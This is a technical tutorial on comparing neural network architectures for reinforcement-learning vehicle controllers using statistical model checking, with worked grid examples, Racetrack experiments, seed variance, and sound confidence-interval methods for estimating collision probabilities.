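# Choosing a neural network architecture for a reinforcement learning controller with statistical model checking

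## What is being chosen, and what statistical model checking measures

Reinforcement learning produces a controller by trial and error. A program, the agent, acts in an environment (usually a simulator) and receives a number, the reward, after each action. Training adjusts the agent to maximize its total reward. In deep reinforcement learning, training adjusts a neural network that takes in a description of the current situation and outputs an action. Someone must choose the network's architecture before training, including the number of layers, the number of units in each layer, and the information the network receives. Statistical model checking estimates, from many simulated runs, how often a system breaks a stated requirement. Engineers can use it to compare trained controllers and, with some care, the network architectures behind them.

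In this example, a vehicle on a grid of square cells starts at rest in the bottom row and has to reach any cell of the top row, six rows up. Walls fill the grid except for the bottom row and two lanes leading up from it. The east lane is five cells to the right of the start and one cell wide. The west lane begins thirteen cells to the left and is two cells wide. The bottom row ends in a wall at the far edge of each lane. At every step the controller commands one of four directions and the vehicle moves one cell. Once the vehicle is moving, the steering fails with probability 0.1 at each command, and the vehicle then continues in its current direction. Driving into a wall ends the run as a collision. The task is a simpler relative of the Racetrack benchmark. *A Review of Validation and Verification of Neural Network-based Policies* (Mazouni, Spieker and colleagues, 2023) describes Racetrack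 as a benchmark in which a vehicle must reach a goal in as few steps as possible without hitting a boundary wall.

### The network and its design

A policy is the rule that the controller follows. Landers and Doryab (2023), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Verification*, define it as a map from each state to probabilities over the available actions. When the policy is a neural network, it takes a description of the state as input and outputs a score for each action. The controller commonly takes the action with the highest score.

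The architecture is the design of the network before training. For the grid, it might have four inputs (column, row, and the two components of the vehicle's velocity), two hidden layers of 64 units each, and four outputs, one per direction. Each hidden unit multiplies its inputs by weights, adds a constant, and applies an activation function to the sum. A popular activation function is the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves other numbers unchanged. This design has 4,740 adjustable weights and constants, compared with 420 if each hidden layer had 16 units. The choice of inputs is also part of the design, and a designer could add the distance to the nearest wall or leave out the velocity.

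Training adjusts the weights to increase the return, the sum of the rewards over a run, r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …, where the discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. The weights start at random values, the agent explores by trying random actions, and the simulated steering fails at random moments. The seed is the number that fixes this randomness for one training run. Training the same architecture on the same task with the same algorithm but a different seed produces different weights, and so a different policy.

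### From a decision process to a Markov chain

The standard model of such a task is a Markov decision process (MDP). It consists of states, actions, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, and the rewards. In the grid, a state is a cell together with a direction of travel. In one such state, the vehicle has driven east along the bottom row and stands below the east lane, with the wall directly ahead. The command "north" takes it up into the lane with probability 0.9, and "west" takes it back along the row with probability 0.9. Either command takes it into the wall with probability 0.1. The other two commands always cause a collision.

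An MDP leaves the choice of command open, so the question "how likely is a collision?" has no answer yet. A policy closes the gap. If it commands "north" in that state, only the first pair of probabilities remains, and once it has settled every state in the same way, what is left is a purely probabilistic system, the induced Markov chain. *COOL-MC* (2026), which applies a tool of that name to policies for maintaining a network of bridges, gives the rule in one line. The probability of moving from state s to state s′ in the chain is the MDP's probability of that move under the action the policy selects in s:

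P_π(s, s′) = P(s, π(s), s′)

Here π(s) is shorthand for the action the policy takes given what it observes in s. If the policy randomises, the chain averages over its actions, weighted by their probabilities. *Probabilistic Model Checking of Stochastic Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2024) builds its model from every action with a probability above zero, whereas an earlier method kept only the most probable action in each state. The two methods analyse different chains, so they can reach different verdicts. The relevant chain is the one that matches how the controller will run.

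Suppose one policy always takes the east lane. Its chain has thirteen states, and only one of them, the corner below the lane, has a random outcome. The vehicle collides with probability 0.1. A second policy drives west and commands "north" as soon as the vehicle reaches the first column of the wide lane. If the steering fails there, the vehicle rolls on into the second column and the policy commands "north" again. The vehicle collides only if the steering fails twice in a row, which has probability 0.01.

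### Reward and requirement

A property is a precise statement about a run. "Reaches the top row within 30 moves without a collision" is true or false of each run, and it has a definite probability under the induced chain. Other properties have a value, such as the number of moves before the run ends, and for these we want the expected value. Landers and Doryab divide the usual requirements into safety (nothing bad ever happens) and liveness (something good eventually happens). A useful property often needs both, because a vehicle that moved back and forth in the middle of the bottom row would rarely collide but would never reach the top row.

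The reward used in training is a separate quantity. For example, the designer might give a reward of 100 minus the number of moves for reaching the goal and zero for a collision, with no discounting.

| | East policy | West policy |
|---|---|---|
| Moves to the goal | 11 | 19, or 20 after one failed turn |
| Average reward | 0.9 × 89 = 80.1 | 0.9 × 81 + 0.09 × 80 = 80.1 |
| Collision probability | 0.10 | 0.01 |

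The two policies have the same average reward, but one collides ten times as often as the other. Training does not favor either one, and an engineer who chooses by average reward has no reason to prefer one over the other.

A collision penalty of 50 would lower the averages to 75.1 and 79.6, and the west policy would win, but the two policies would tie again if the west route were four or five moves longer. Rewarding the requirement itself is also difficult. According to the project page for *Deep Statistical Model Checking*, a method for testing neural network policies, safety objectives typically give degenerate reward structures, which designers must replace with a proxy before training works. For instance, a reward of 1 for a safe arrival and 0 for everything else gives the agent no guidance until it first arrives by luck. Maximising average reward may also disregard rare but critical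 situations, according to the same page.

Checking decisions one at a time does not solve this either. *Formally-Sharp DAgger for MCTS* (2023), a paper on training a fast network to imitate a slow planner, gives the example of Frozen Lake, a game in which the player crosses ice with holes in it. A network may agree with the expert in every state except one, where it steps towards a hole, and so play poorly despite almost perfect accuracy. On the grid, a policy could copy the east policy everywhere except at the corner, command "east" there, and crash in every run. A wrong decision matters more the more often runs reach the state where it is made, so the paper argues for judging a policy on simulated runs.

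### Three kinds of tool

Statistical model checking samples such runs. At each step, the simulator passes the current state to the network, the network returns an action, and the simulator draws the next state according to the MDP's probabilities. When the run ends, the program records whether the property held. The estimate is the fraction of runs in which it held, reported with a margin of error and a confidence level, for example "collision probability 0.10, within 0.01 either way, at 95% confidence". Deep statistical model checking (DSMC) is this procedure with a neural network supplying the actions. It treats the network as a black box, so the network's internal design hardly matters to the method, but Mazouni and colleagues point out that it does require a formal, executable model of the task. Repeating the estimate from different starting cells shows where the policy is weak. The estimate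 is never a proof, since a hundred runs of the west policy, which has a 1% collision probability, would show no collision more than one time in three (0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37). Only further runs reduce that kind of error.

Probabilistic model checking computes the same probability without sampling. The program builds every state that the chain can reach and numerically solves the equations that link their probabilities. *COOL-MC* uses the model checker Storm to do this. For the east policy the result is 0.1, with no confidence level. Storm also accepts an MDP with no policy fixed and can then compute the best value any policy could achieve. On the grid the highest achievable probability of a safe arrival is 0.99, so no network can be safer than the west policy. The size of the state space limits this method. A second vehicle with its own position and direction would roughly square the number of states,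 and realistic models soon become too large for the computer's memory.

Neural network verification analyzes the network as a mathematical function instead of using simulated runs. *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, 2026) describes a query as a network, a region of inputs, and a set of forbidden outputs. For example, if the vehicle's position sensor can be wrong by up to 0.3 of a cell, the query at the corner below the east lane would be whether any column reading between 4.7 and 5.3 makes the network command something other than "north". There are infinitely many such readings, so testing cannot cover them all. A verifier covers them by computing with whole ranges. If a ReLU unit computes 2x + 8y, with x and y each between 0 and 1, its output must be between 0 and 10. The verifier returns either a proof that no forbidden output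 occurs or an input that produces one. Some methods instead return the smallest disturbance that causes a violation. Faster methods, which overestimate the ranges, sometimes return no verdict.

Exact answers take much more computation as networks grow. Each ReLU unit has two cases, zero or positive, and Landers and Doryab note that the number of linear pieces a solver may have to check grows exponentially with the number of units. The network with two layers of 16 units has 2³² combinations of cases, about four billion, and the one with two layers of 64 has 2¹²⁸. Verifiers rule out most combinations without checking them individually, but the architecture still affects whether a proof is feasible.

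A passed query covers only one decision. The east policy could command "north" at the corner for every sensor reading, pass the check, and still collide in a tenth of its runs, because the fault is in the steering and the choice of a lane with no room to spare. Marzari and colleagues note that a policy can be robust at each step and still become unsafe as small errors compound over a long run. They distinguish step-wise checks from multi-step verification, which includes the environment and checks whether any run can reach an unsafe state. Multi-step verification is harder, and the computation it needs grows quickly with the length of the run.

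### One architecture, many policies

All three kinds of tool start from a trained network. Marzari and colleagues define their whole field as post-training verification, and their comparison of tools covers architecture only as the type of network each tool accepts. But an engineer chooses the architecture before training. An engineer who picks "two layers of 64 units" is picking a procedure that will yield different policies with different seeds.

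The performance of those policies often varies widely. Tanaka and Mahmood (2026), in *Performance Variation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained 100 agents on each of 59 simulated control tasks, changing only the seed. With PPO, a standard training algorithm, about 30% of the runs failed on a task that requires swinging a pendulum upright. On another task, in which a two-legged figure has to stand, the returns ranged from about 200 to 900 on a scale that ends at 1,000. These scores average over the whole of training, so they partly reflect how fast each agent learned, but the spread was no smaller at the end of training. Over 21 tasks, the gap between the 5th and the 95th percentile run averaged 29% of the scale for PPO when every episode counted, and 33% when only the last 100,000 steps did.

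The design of the network can change this spread. When Tanaka and Mahmood added layers that normalise the signals inside the network, runs of PPO varied less, while those of SAC, another common algorithm, mostly did not. An architecture may therefore be the best choice because it rarely produces a bad policy, even if its best policy is unremarkable. Finding out how often it produces a bad policy takes more than one training run.

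Chance differences between training runs can look like an effect of architecture. *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (2017) trained ten agents with identical settings on a simulated running task, split them into two groups of five, and found a statistically significant difference between the groups (p = 0.0016). If someone had labelled one group "small network" and the other "large network", the difference would have looked like an effect of size. *Hyperparameters in Reinforcement Learning and How To Tune Them* (2023) reports that a configuration selected because it looks good on one seed can have a low average across others.

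These experiments measured reward, and collision rates may vary more or less than reward does. On the grid, one architecture could learn the east route with some seeds and the west route with others. Every run would end with an average reward of 80.1, but the collision probability would be 0.10 or 0.01 depending on the seed. Statistical model checking would measure either policy correctly. But if the engineer trained one network of each size, and the smaller one learned the west route while the larger one learned the east, the measurements would show a tenfold difference in collision probability. Only training each size with several seeds could reveal that network size did not cause the difference.

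## Setting up the candidates and the requirement

Before training anything, the engineer has to decide which architectures to try, how to train them, and what counts as passing. Each decision can change which network ranks first, so it is best to write them down at the start and keep them fixed.

The project in this example and all its numbers are invented. An engineer needs a controller for a vehicle on a map with 200 free cells, larger than the one in the grid example. As in that example, the vehicle takes one of four commands per step, and its steering fails with probability 0.1. The lanes are wider, so a good policy collides in well under 1% of runs. The engineer will try 12 architectures, all fully connected ReLU networks, in which every unit receives the output of every unit in the previous layer. They have 1, 2 or 3 hidden layers of 16, 32, 64 or 128 units each. Training each architecture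 with 5 seeds gives 60 policies. The requirement is that the probability of a collision within 100 steps is at most 1%.

### The range of architectures

With the four inputs and four outputs of the earlier grid network, the 12 architectures have these numbers of adjustable weights and constants:

| Units per layer | 1 hidden layer | 2 hidden layers | 3 hidden layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 148 | 420 | 692 |
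| 32 | 292 | 1,348 | 2,404 |
| 64 | 580 | 4,740 | 8,900 |
| 128 | 1,156 | 17,668 | 34,180 |

Adding a layer also adds weights. Two layers of 64 units have about eight times as many weights as one layer of 64, so if the deeper network does better, either the depth or the extra weights could be the reason. Comparing one layer of 128 with two layers of 32 tests depth more fairly, because the two networks are close in size. *Deep vs Shallow Reinforcement Learning for low-dimensional continuous control tasks* (Arnaoutis, 2019), a master's thesis at Delft, compared two networks of about 40,000 weights, one with a single layer of 10,000 units and the other with two layers of 200. Both learned to reproduce a known function that gives the expected return from each angle and speed of a pendulum, and the two-layer network was more accurate.

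All 12 architectures use ReLU, partly because many verification tools handle it well. A common alternative is tanh, a smooth function with outputs between −1 and 1.

None of the 12 candidates has memory, so the command depends only on the current inputs. This is enough if the inputs contain everything needed to choose the command. If the designer left out the velocity, a vehicle heading north through a cell would look the same as one heading east, and the network would have to give both the same command. Adding the previous position to the inputs would fix this. So would a recurrent network, which carries internal values from one step to the next. But the states of the induced Markov chain would then have to include those values, which would make exact analysis much harder.

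Removing an input sometimes helps. Arnaoutis left out the horizontal position of a simulated one-legged hopping robot because the best movement does not depend on how far the robot has already travelled. Time can also be a relevant input. For one task in *DSMC Evaluation Stages*, Gros, Groß and colleagues (2023) included the number of steps taken so far. They also included a description of every grid cell, and widened the hidden layers from 64 to 128 units to accommodate it.

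Arnaoutis also tried replacing the pendulum's angle and speed with 441 numbers, each tied to one region of the possible angles and speeds. All ten single-layer networks then learned the task, up from nine. The same change did not help on a second task. Because the change also made the network's first layer far larger, the extra weights could explain the pendulum result.

### The requirement

A threshold is only useful if some policy can meet it. On the earlier grid, the best possible policy collides in 1% of runs, so a limit of 0.5% would have rejected every network of every size. One of the Racetrack maps in *DSMC Evaluation Stages* is more extreme. Commands fail only 10% of the time, but the passages are so long and narrow that no policy can cross the map without a high risk of crashing.

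In the invented project, each run starts at rest in one of 200 equally likely free cells. The 1% limit therefore applies to the average over start cells. A policy that always crashed from two of the cells and never from the other 198 would meet it exactly. If the real vehicle will often start from one of those two cells, the engineer should instead require a crash probability of at most 1% from every start cell, which takes far more runs to check.

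A crash at step 101 does not count, so the time limit favors slow policies. Policies can also avoid crashes by going nowhere. When Gros, Groß and colleagues set a high penalty for crashing, the policy learned to drive in circles. The engineer should therefore also count how often each policy reaches the goal. For simplicity, this example assumes that all 60 policies reach the goal in nearly every run that does not end in a collision.

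The engineer also has to decide how much detail the simulated task contains. Moving obstacles add especially many states. *Safe Reinforcement Learning Through Regret and State Restorations in Evaluation Stages* (Gros, Müller and colleagues, 2025) reports at most about 100,000 to 300,000 states for each of three Racetrack maps, but about 30 billion for a small grid with a door and several randomly moving obstacles. With a model that large, the engineer usually can't compute exact probabilities and has to estimate them by sampling.

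### Training settings, seeds and checkpoints

The engineer trains every network with deep Q-learning (DQN), so the network's score for each action estimates the return that will follow. The program stores the agent's past moves in a replay buffer and repeatedly adjusts the network on random samples from it. Each of the 60 networks trains for 100,000 episodes (attempts at the task), or six million in total.

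Using the same settings for every architecture can make the comparison unfair, because settings that suit one network may not suit another. For example, the learning rate controls how much each adjustment changes the weights, and a rate that works for two layers of 64 may be too high for three layers of 128. Trying three learning rates on each of the 12 architectures, with two seeds each, would take 72 extra training runs, more than the 60 in the comparison itself. The engineer instead uses one rate for everything, which saves a lot of time but means that an architecture could do badly only because the rate did not suit it.

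How many seeds are enough depends on what they are for. Afshar and Pacchiano (2025), in *Improved Training Mechanism for Reinforcement Learning via Online Model Selection*, give a formula for the case where the aim is one good policy. If each training run fails with probability γ, and the engineer accepts a probability δ that every run fails, the number of runs needed is

M = log δ / log γ, rounded up

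If an architecture fails in 30% of runs, for example, four runs are enough to bring the chance that they all fail below 1%. Five seeds per architecture are therefore plenty for finding a good policy, but too few to measure how reliable the architecture is. The same architecture would get through five runs without failing about one time in six (0.7⁵ ≈ 0.17), and would then look perfectly reliable.

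Each training run also produces many versions of the network, and the engineer has to pick one. Meerkamp (2020), in *Deep Statistical Model Refinement*, points out that the average reward usually levels off after a while, which makes it hard to tell when to stop training. Keeping the last version is risky, since some of the hopping robots in Arnaoutis's experiments learned a good policy early and lost it before training ended. In the invented project, the program saves a checkpoint every 10,000 episodes, tests each of the ten in 1,000 simulated runs, and keeps the one with the most safe arrivals. The engineer does not reuse these test runs to estimate the collision probability, because the chosen checkpoint may have scored best partly by luck.

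### What experiments show about architecture

Experiments have shown large differences between architectures, but the best design changes from task to task. In 2019, Arnaoutis compared networks with one and two hidden layers on three simulated tasks, using DDPG, a training algorithm for continuous commands such as voltages. The algorithm and tasks are simple by current standards, but the experiment's design is still instructive because most of the comparisons used ten seeds.

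On the pendulum task, Arnaoutis compared one layer of 128 units with two layers of 20, which gives both networks about 500 weights. One of the ten single-layer networks failed to learn, compared with three of the ten two-layer networks. The second task was to move a metal ball to a set position with electromagnets, using one layer of 512 units or two layers of 64. Four single-layer networks failed on this task, compared with one two-layer network. On the hopping robot, the two designs earned similar rewards, although there were only five single-layer runs because a software license expired.

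The numbers are too small to conclude that shallow networks suit pendulums and deep ones suit magnets. If depth made no difference, chance would still produce a split at least as uneven as the pendulum result 58% of the time, and one at least as uneven as the magnet result 30% of the time. Arnaoutis says much the same about the pendulum runs. The magnet result has somewhat better support. The ball had always started in the same place, which might have favored the deeper network, so Arnaoutis repeated the training with random starting positions, and the two-layer networks still did better.

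Afshar and Pacchiano's more recent experiment compares architectures while they are still training. They took three DQN agents with different network designs and four Atari video games. A program called the selector chooses one agent at a time to play an episode, and only that agent learns from it. The selector gives each agent a score,

φ = d√n

where n is the number of episodes the agent has played and d is an estimate of how far it falls short of the best possible play. The agent with the lowest score plays next. All agents start with the same d, and the selector doubles an agent's d when its average reward is too far below another agent's for chance to explain. Because the selector always picks the lowest score, the scores stay roughly level, and each agent's share of the episodes ends up proportional to 1/d². An agent with twice the d of another gets a quarter as many episodes.

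| Game | Network 1 | Network 2 | Network 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 29% | 43% | 28% |
| Ms. Pac-Man | 40% | 41% | 19% |
| Asterix | 29% | 46% | 25% |
| Pong | 21% | 58% | 21% |

The choice of network made a large difference in Afshar and Pacchiano's experiments. When they trained the three networks separately, network 2 did best and network 3 failed in almost every game. The selector had no access to these results, but during training it gave network 2 the largest share of the episodes in all four games and reached about the same reward as network 2 trained alone.

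This result warrants caution because the experiment used only three seeds and the selector hardly distinguished between networks 1 and 2 in Ms. Pac-Man. Network 3 received between 19% and 28% of the episodes despite failing almost everywhere. The method would also scale poorly to 12 architectures, because its guaranteed limit on lost reward grows in proportion to the number of agents. It also trains the weaker agents less, so their final policies are a poor guide to what those architectures could do with a full training budget. The method is a good way to get one strong policy, but a fair comparison of architectures needs equal training.

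Both experiments measured reward, which can hide differences in safety, so the engineer still has to measure collisions for each of the 60 policies.

### Weak networks and weak training

An architecture may do badly because the network cannot represent a good policy with any weights, or because good weights exist but training failed to find them. Statistical model checking measures how often the trained policy collides, so it cannot distinguish between these causes.

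Arnaoutis's pendulum experiments include an example of the second case. When the networks were trained on correct values computed by another method, one and two hidden layers worked equally well for controlling the pendulum. Arnaoutis then replaced those values with the networks' own current estimates, which served as the targets for the next round of training. The two-layer network became much worse at swinging the pendulum up, although its training error was lower than the single-layer network's. It could represent a good solution, since it had already done so, but the new training procedure did not produce one.

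DSMC can also be part of training. The idea of *DSMC Evaluation Stages* is to pause training at regular intervals, use DSMC to find where the policy is weak, and then train more on those places. Meerkamp's thesis describes an earlier version of this loop.

On Racetrack, the program first trains the network for 10,000 episodes in the ordinary way. It then places the car at rest in each free cell of the map and uses DSMC to estimate how well the policy does from there, on a scale from 0 to 1. This score, E, can measure either the average return or the probability of reaching the goal. Training then continues for another 10,000 episodes, with more attention to the cells where E is low, and the cycle repeats ten times.

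There are two ways to direct this attention. The first is to start more episodes in weak cells. If all cells were equally likely starting points originally, the new probability of starting in a cell is proportional to

1 − E + 0.2

Suppose there were only two cells, with scores of 0.9 and 0.4. Their weights would be 0.3 and 0.8, so 27% of episodes would start in the first cell and 73% in the second. The added 0.2 ensures that even a cell with a perfect score gets some training, since otherwise the network might forget what it had learned there. The second way changes the sampling from the replay buffer instead of the starting cells, so that the network learns more often from episodes that began in weak cells.

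Gros, Groß and colleagues compared both versions with ordinary DQN. Every network had two hidden layers of 64 ReLU units, and every method trained for the same number of episodes. Evaluation stages reduced the variance of the return across the map by up to about 40% and slightly raised the average return. When the evaluation stages measured the probability of reaching the goal, that probability rose on two of the three maps, mostly in dead ends where the car has to drive away from the goal before it can reach it. It did not improve on the third map, which has a simpler layout.

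These gains came without any change to the network, but the paper reports the best result from several training runs, so an engineer might see a smaller gain in a typical run. The method also used more simulation in total than ordinary DQN did, because the evaluation stages need simulated runs in addition to the training episodes.

Changing the training algorithm had an even more visible effect. The same paper reports results for networks of this structure trained with A2C, an algorithm that directly adjusts action probabilities. On the hardest map, the A2C policy could reach the goal only from nearby cells, while the DQN policies could reach it from much of the map. Evaluation stages improved A2C's results, but they remained worse than DQN's. An engineer who had tried only A2C could easily have concluded that two layers of 64 were too small for the task.

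Evaluation stages only work if the task has many possible starting states. Gros, Müller and colleagues removed this restriction in a later method called RARE, which saves states that the agent visits during training and starts new episodes from them. RARE also chooses where to train differently. It concentrates on the states where the current score is furthest below the best score that any earlier policy achieved from a similar state. It uses this gap because a low score alone may mean either that the policy is bad or that the state is dangerous for any policy, and in the second case more training is a waste of time.

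On one example map, ordinary DQN reached the goal with probability 0.5 and RARE with probability 0.74. Go-Explore, an existing method that also restarts from saved states but picks the least-visited ones, reached it with probability 0.65. On the grid with a door and moving obstacles, DQN never found the goal, but RARE did. The averages in the main comparisons leave out training runs in which the agent never reached the goal, so they measure how good the successful policies were, not how often training succeeded. Scherer (2025) also notes that RARE had so far worked only in discrete settings, so it is unclear how well it would work on a physical robot.

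In the invented project, a failed check is therefore not enough to rule out an architecture. Suppose all five policies with two layers of 16 units collide in about 3% of runs. The engineer could train that architecture again with evaluation stages. If the collision probability fell below 1%, the network was large enough and the original training was the problem. If it stayed at 3%, the engineer would have more reason to reject the small network, though another training method might still succeed. The engineer would also have to retrain the larger networks in the same way before comparing them with the small one. Retraining all 12 architectures would take another 60 training runs.

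## Estimating how often one trained controller fails

One of the 60 policies in the invented project is a network with two hidden layers of 32 units. The engineer wants to estimate how often it collides within 100 steps and to know how far that estimate could be from the true rate.

### Running the network in the simulator

For each run, DSMC places the vehicle in a random free cell and lets the network drive until the vehicle collides, reaches the goal or has taken 100 steps. The program switches off the random actions the agent used to explore during training. Every run gets fresh random numbers, so the runs are independent. DSMC records a 1 for a collision and a 0 otherwise, and the average over all runs is the estimated collision probability.

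Since DSMC treats the network as a black box, the procedure is the same for all 12 architectures. A network can return an action that the model does not allow in the current state. In *Analyzing neural network behavior through deep statistical model checking*, Gros, Hermanns and colleagues (2022) send such a run to a "stalled" state, where it stays. Using the network's best allowed action instead would have hidden a fault in the policy.

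### The Racetrack experiments

Gros, Hermanns and colleagues tested DSMC on three Racetrack maps, Barto-small, Barto-big and Ring. At each step the controller chooses one of nine accelerations, which change the horizontal and vertical speeds by −1, 0 or 1 each. With probability 0.2 the acceleration fails and the vehicle keeps its old speed. The network has 15 inputs, including the distance to the nearest wall in eight directions. The researchers tried a range of architectures and settled on two hidden layers of 64 ReLU units, which was simple but learned the task. All their published results use this design, so the results compare policies rather than architectures.

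They ran DSMC separately from every free cell of each map, with the vehicle starting at rest, and estimated each probability to within 0.01 at 95% confidence. The crash probability was below 0.1 from most cells on Barto-small, but above 0.5 on large parts of the other two maps. It generally rose with distance from the goal, although on Barto-small it was also fairly high in the left turn just before the goal.

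Gros and colleagues separated the policy's faults from the difficulty of the task by computing the highest probability of reaching the goal that any policy could achieve. They did this on a more slippery version of the Barto-big road, where accelerations failed half the time. The network, which had trained with accelerations failing 20% of the time, matched the best possible policy only near the goal line and did much worse elsewhere. Even the best policy could not always reach the goal, so the slippery road explains part of the network's shortfall.

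Two problems did not show up in the learning curves. On Barto-big, the average return and the overall probability of reaching the goal rose slightly between 70,000 and 90,000 training episodes, but in one area near the start that probability fell below 0.25. On Ring, an agent that always trained from the start line ignored the top part of the map because it had first found the goal by the bottom route and kept using it. Starting the training episodes from random cells fixed this.

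The experiments also show how much computing time DSMC needs. Each call to the network took 1 to 4 milliseconds. To test larger tasks, Gros and colleagues divided each cell of Barto-big into up to 25 smaller cells, which raised the number of states from millions to almost 150 million. The time per start cell grew only in proportion to the size of the map, because runs became longer while the number of runs hardly changed. But the number of start cells also grew, and the whole scaling study took 158,377 hours of processing time.

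The number of runs depended much more on the policy. Policies that nearly always crashed or nearly always reached the goal needed few runs, while those in between needed many, because their results varied more from run to run. A half-trained network can therefore take longer to check than a well-trained one of the same size.

An error of 0.01 is small enough to distinguish a crash probability of 0.1 from one of 0.5, but too large for the invented project, where the limit itself is 0.01.

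### From a count of collisions to an interval

If the engineer simulates 10,000 runs and 50 of them end in a collision, the estimated collision probability is 0.5%. An interval around this estimate should contain the true probability with a stated confidence, usually 95%. The remaining 5%, written δ, is the accepted risk that the interval misses the true probability. *Sound Statistical Model Checking for Probabilities and Expected Rewards* (Budde, Hartmanns and colleagues, 2024) calls a method sound if its intervals miss with probability at most δ, whatever the true probability is. Many common methods keep the risk of a miss near δ only on average over all possible true probabilities, so their intervals can miss much more often for some of them.

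The simplest sound method uses Hoeffding's inequality. If p is the true probability and p̂ the estimate from k runs, then

P(|p̂ − p| ≥ ε) ≤ 2e^(−2kε²)

Setting the right-hand side equal to δ and solving for k gives the number of runs needed for an error of at most ε:

k = ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

For ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, this is 3.689 / 0.0002, or 18,445 runs after rounding up. The formula does not use the number of collisions, so it requires as many runs when the policy almost never collides as when it collides half the time.

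The Clopper–Pearson interval does use the number of collisions observed. For 50 collisions, its upper end is the collision probability at which 50 or fewer would have a 2.5% chance, and its lower end is the probability at which 50 or more would have that chance. The method is sound for any number of runs because it uses the exact probabilities of the possible counts. According to Budde and colleagues, 9,701 runs are enough for an error of 0.01 even in the worst case, when the true probability is near one half.

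The normal interval approximates the distribution of the error with a bell curve:

p̂ ± 1.96 √(p̂(1 − p̂)/k)

Student's t interval replaces 1.96 with a slightly larger number when there are few runs. Neither method is sound. For the engineer's 50 collisions in 10,000 runs, the methods give:

| Method | 95% interval | Sound |
|---|---|---|
| Hoeffding | 0 to 1.86% | Yes |
| Clopper–Pearson | 0.37% to 0.66% | Yes |
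| Normal | 0.36% to 0.64% | No |
| Student's t | 0.36% to 0.64% | No |

With this much data, the unsound intervals are close to Clopper–Pearson, but they fail when collisions are few. For example, 100 runs of the west policy from the first grid would often show no collisions. The nominal 95% normal interval would then run from 0 to 0 and miss the true collision rate of 1%.

To check the requirement, the engineer compares the whole interval with the 1% limit. The policy passes if the upper end is at most 1% and fails if the lower end is at least 1%. If the limit lies inside the interval, the result is undecided. Here the policy passes with the Clopper–Pearson interval, but the result is undecided with the Hoeffding interval.

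The smallest possible test is a series of runs with no collision. A policy that collides in 1% of runs has a 0.99^k probability of no collision in k runs, which drops below 5% at k = 299. So 299 runs without a collision support the claim that the collision rate is at most 1%, at 95% confidence. This claim is one-sided, so the whole 5% risk is on the upper limit. The two-sided interval puts only 2.5% there and would need 368 runs.

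The test needs few runs, but it rejects many good policies. A policy with a true collision probability of 0.5% completes 299 runs without a collision only 22% of the time. Simulating 3,000 runs and accepting up to 20 collisions is better. The same policy then passes about 92% of the time, while one with a collision probability of exactly 1% still passes less than 5% of the time.

### Stopping early

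Adding runs until the answer looks clear raises the risk of a false pass. Suppose the engineer simulates 299 runs and sees one collision. A test planned from the start with 473 runs could allow one collision and still support "at most 1%", so the engineer simulates another 174 runs, sees no more collisions and declares a pass. But this gives the policy two chances to pass. A policy that collides in exactly 1% of runs passes at the first look, with no collisions, 5.0% of the time and at the second look another 2.6% of the time. The total risk of a false pass is therefore 7.6%, and it grows with every further look.

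The Chow–Robbins method recomputes a confidence interval based on the normal approximation after every run and stops as soon as the interval is narrow enough. Budde and colleagues show that this is unsound, even with Clopper–Pearson intervals, because the width of the interval depends on the estimate. Of the ten tools in their survey that can run until they reach a target width, only two used a sound method for probabilities by default. The earlier default in modes, the statistical model checker used for the Racetrack experiments, was a method by Chen that seems reliable in tests but lacks a complete proof.

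The simplest remedy is to calculate the number of runs in advance. A two-step method can require fewer runs. The engineer might allot 0.01 of the 0.05 risk to a rough interval from a first batch, and the remaining 0.04 to a second batch whose size is calculated from the worst case inside the rough interval.

In *Statistical Verification of Learning-Based Cyber-Physical Systems*, Zarei, Wang and Pajic (2020) checked neural controllers by looking at the results repeatedly. The controllers were for a car that has to climb a hill, a two-legged walking robot and a magnet held in the air by an electromagnet. They wrote the requirements in signal temporal logic, a notation for conditions on quantities that change over time. For example, ◇[0,10](x > 0.6) means that the car's position x exceeds 0.6 at some moment in the first 10 seconds. Replacing ◇ with □ would mean that x exceeds 0.6 throughout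 those 10 seconds.

For each requirement they asked whether its probability was above a threshold. Their program simulated runs in batches, used the Clopper–Pearson formula after each batch to calculate the risk of a wrong answer, and stopped when the risk was low enough. With the permitted risk set at 1%, the program needed these numbers of runs on average:

| System | Units in hidden layers | Requirement | Threshold | Runs |
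|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 25, 15 | Reaches the hilltop within 7 s | 0.9 | 5 |
| Car | 25, 15 | Reaches the hilltop within 10 s | 0.9 | 160 |
| Robot | 400, 400 | Walks past 2.4 safely within 5 s | 0.88 | 42 |
| Robot | 400, 400 | Walks past 3.0 safely within 5 s | 0.88 | 140 |
| Magnet | Seven layers of 5 | Tracking error stays below 1.00 for 5 s | 0.5 | 16 |
| Magnet | Seven layers of 5 | Tracking error stays below 1.10 for 5 s | 0.5 | 330 |

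The counts are lower when the true probability is farther from the threshold. They are also low because the thresholds are moderate. Showing that a robot succeeds at least 88% of the time takes far less data than showing that it fails at most 1% of the time.

The robot passed the test at a distance of 2.4 and failed it at 3.0. The other results are harder to use. The car was clearly below the threshold at 7 seconds, but the paper's text and table give different results for 10 seconds. For the magnet, according to the text, the error stays below 1.05 with probability at least 0.5 but does not stay below 1.1 with probability at least 0.5, which is impossible because any error below 1.05 is also below 1.1. The table makes sense if its entries show whether the probability is below the threshold rather than above it, in which case the median error lies between 1.05 and 1.10.

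Zarei and colleagues state that the risk of a wrong answer stays within the chosen limit, but their stopping rule is very similar to one that Budde and colleagues found unsound. Their experiments cannot show whether the limit holds, because they repeated each check 100 times and counted how often the answer agreed with the majority. A mistake shared by most repetitions would therefore look like high accuracy. The lowest agreement was 92%, for the magnet with a permitted risk of 5%. If the true risk were exactly 5%, a result of 92% or lower would occur by chance about 13% of the time.

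The study shows that large networks can be quick to check. The robot's controller had two layers of 400 units and was too large for the exact verification tools of the time, but its 160 runs took about half a second. The magnet's 330 runs took 55 seconds, although its network had only 35 hidden units. The simulator probably accounted for most of that time.

### Rare failures

To show with 95% confidence that the controller collides in at most 0.01% of runs, the engineer needs 29,956 runs without a single collision, about 100 times as many as for a limit of 1%. If each network call takes 1 to 4 milliseconds and each run has 100 steps, the network calls alone would take between 50 minutes and 3.3 hours with one run at a time.

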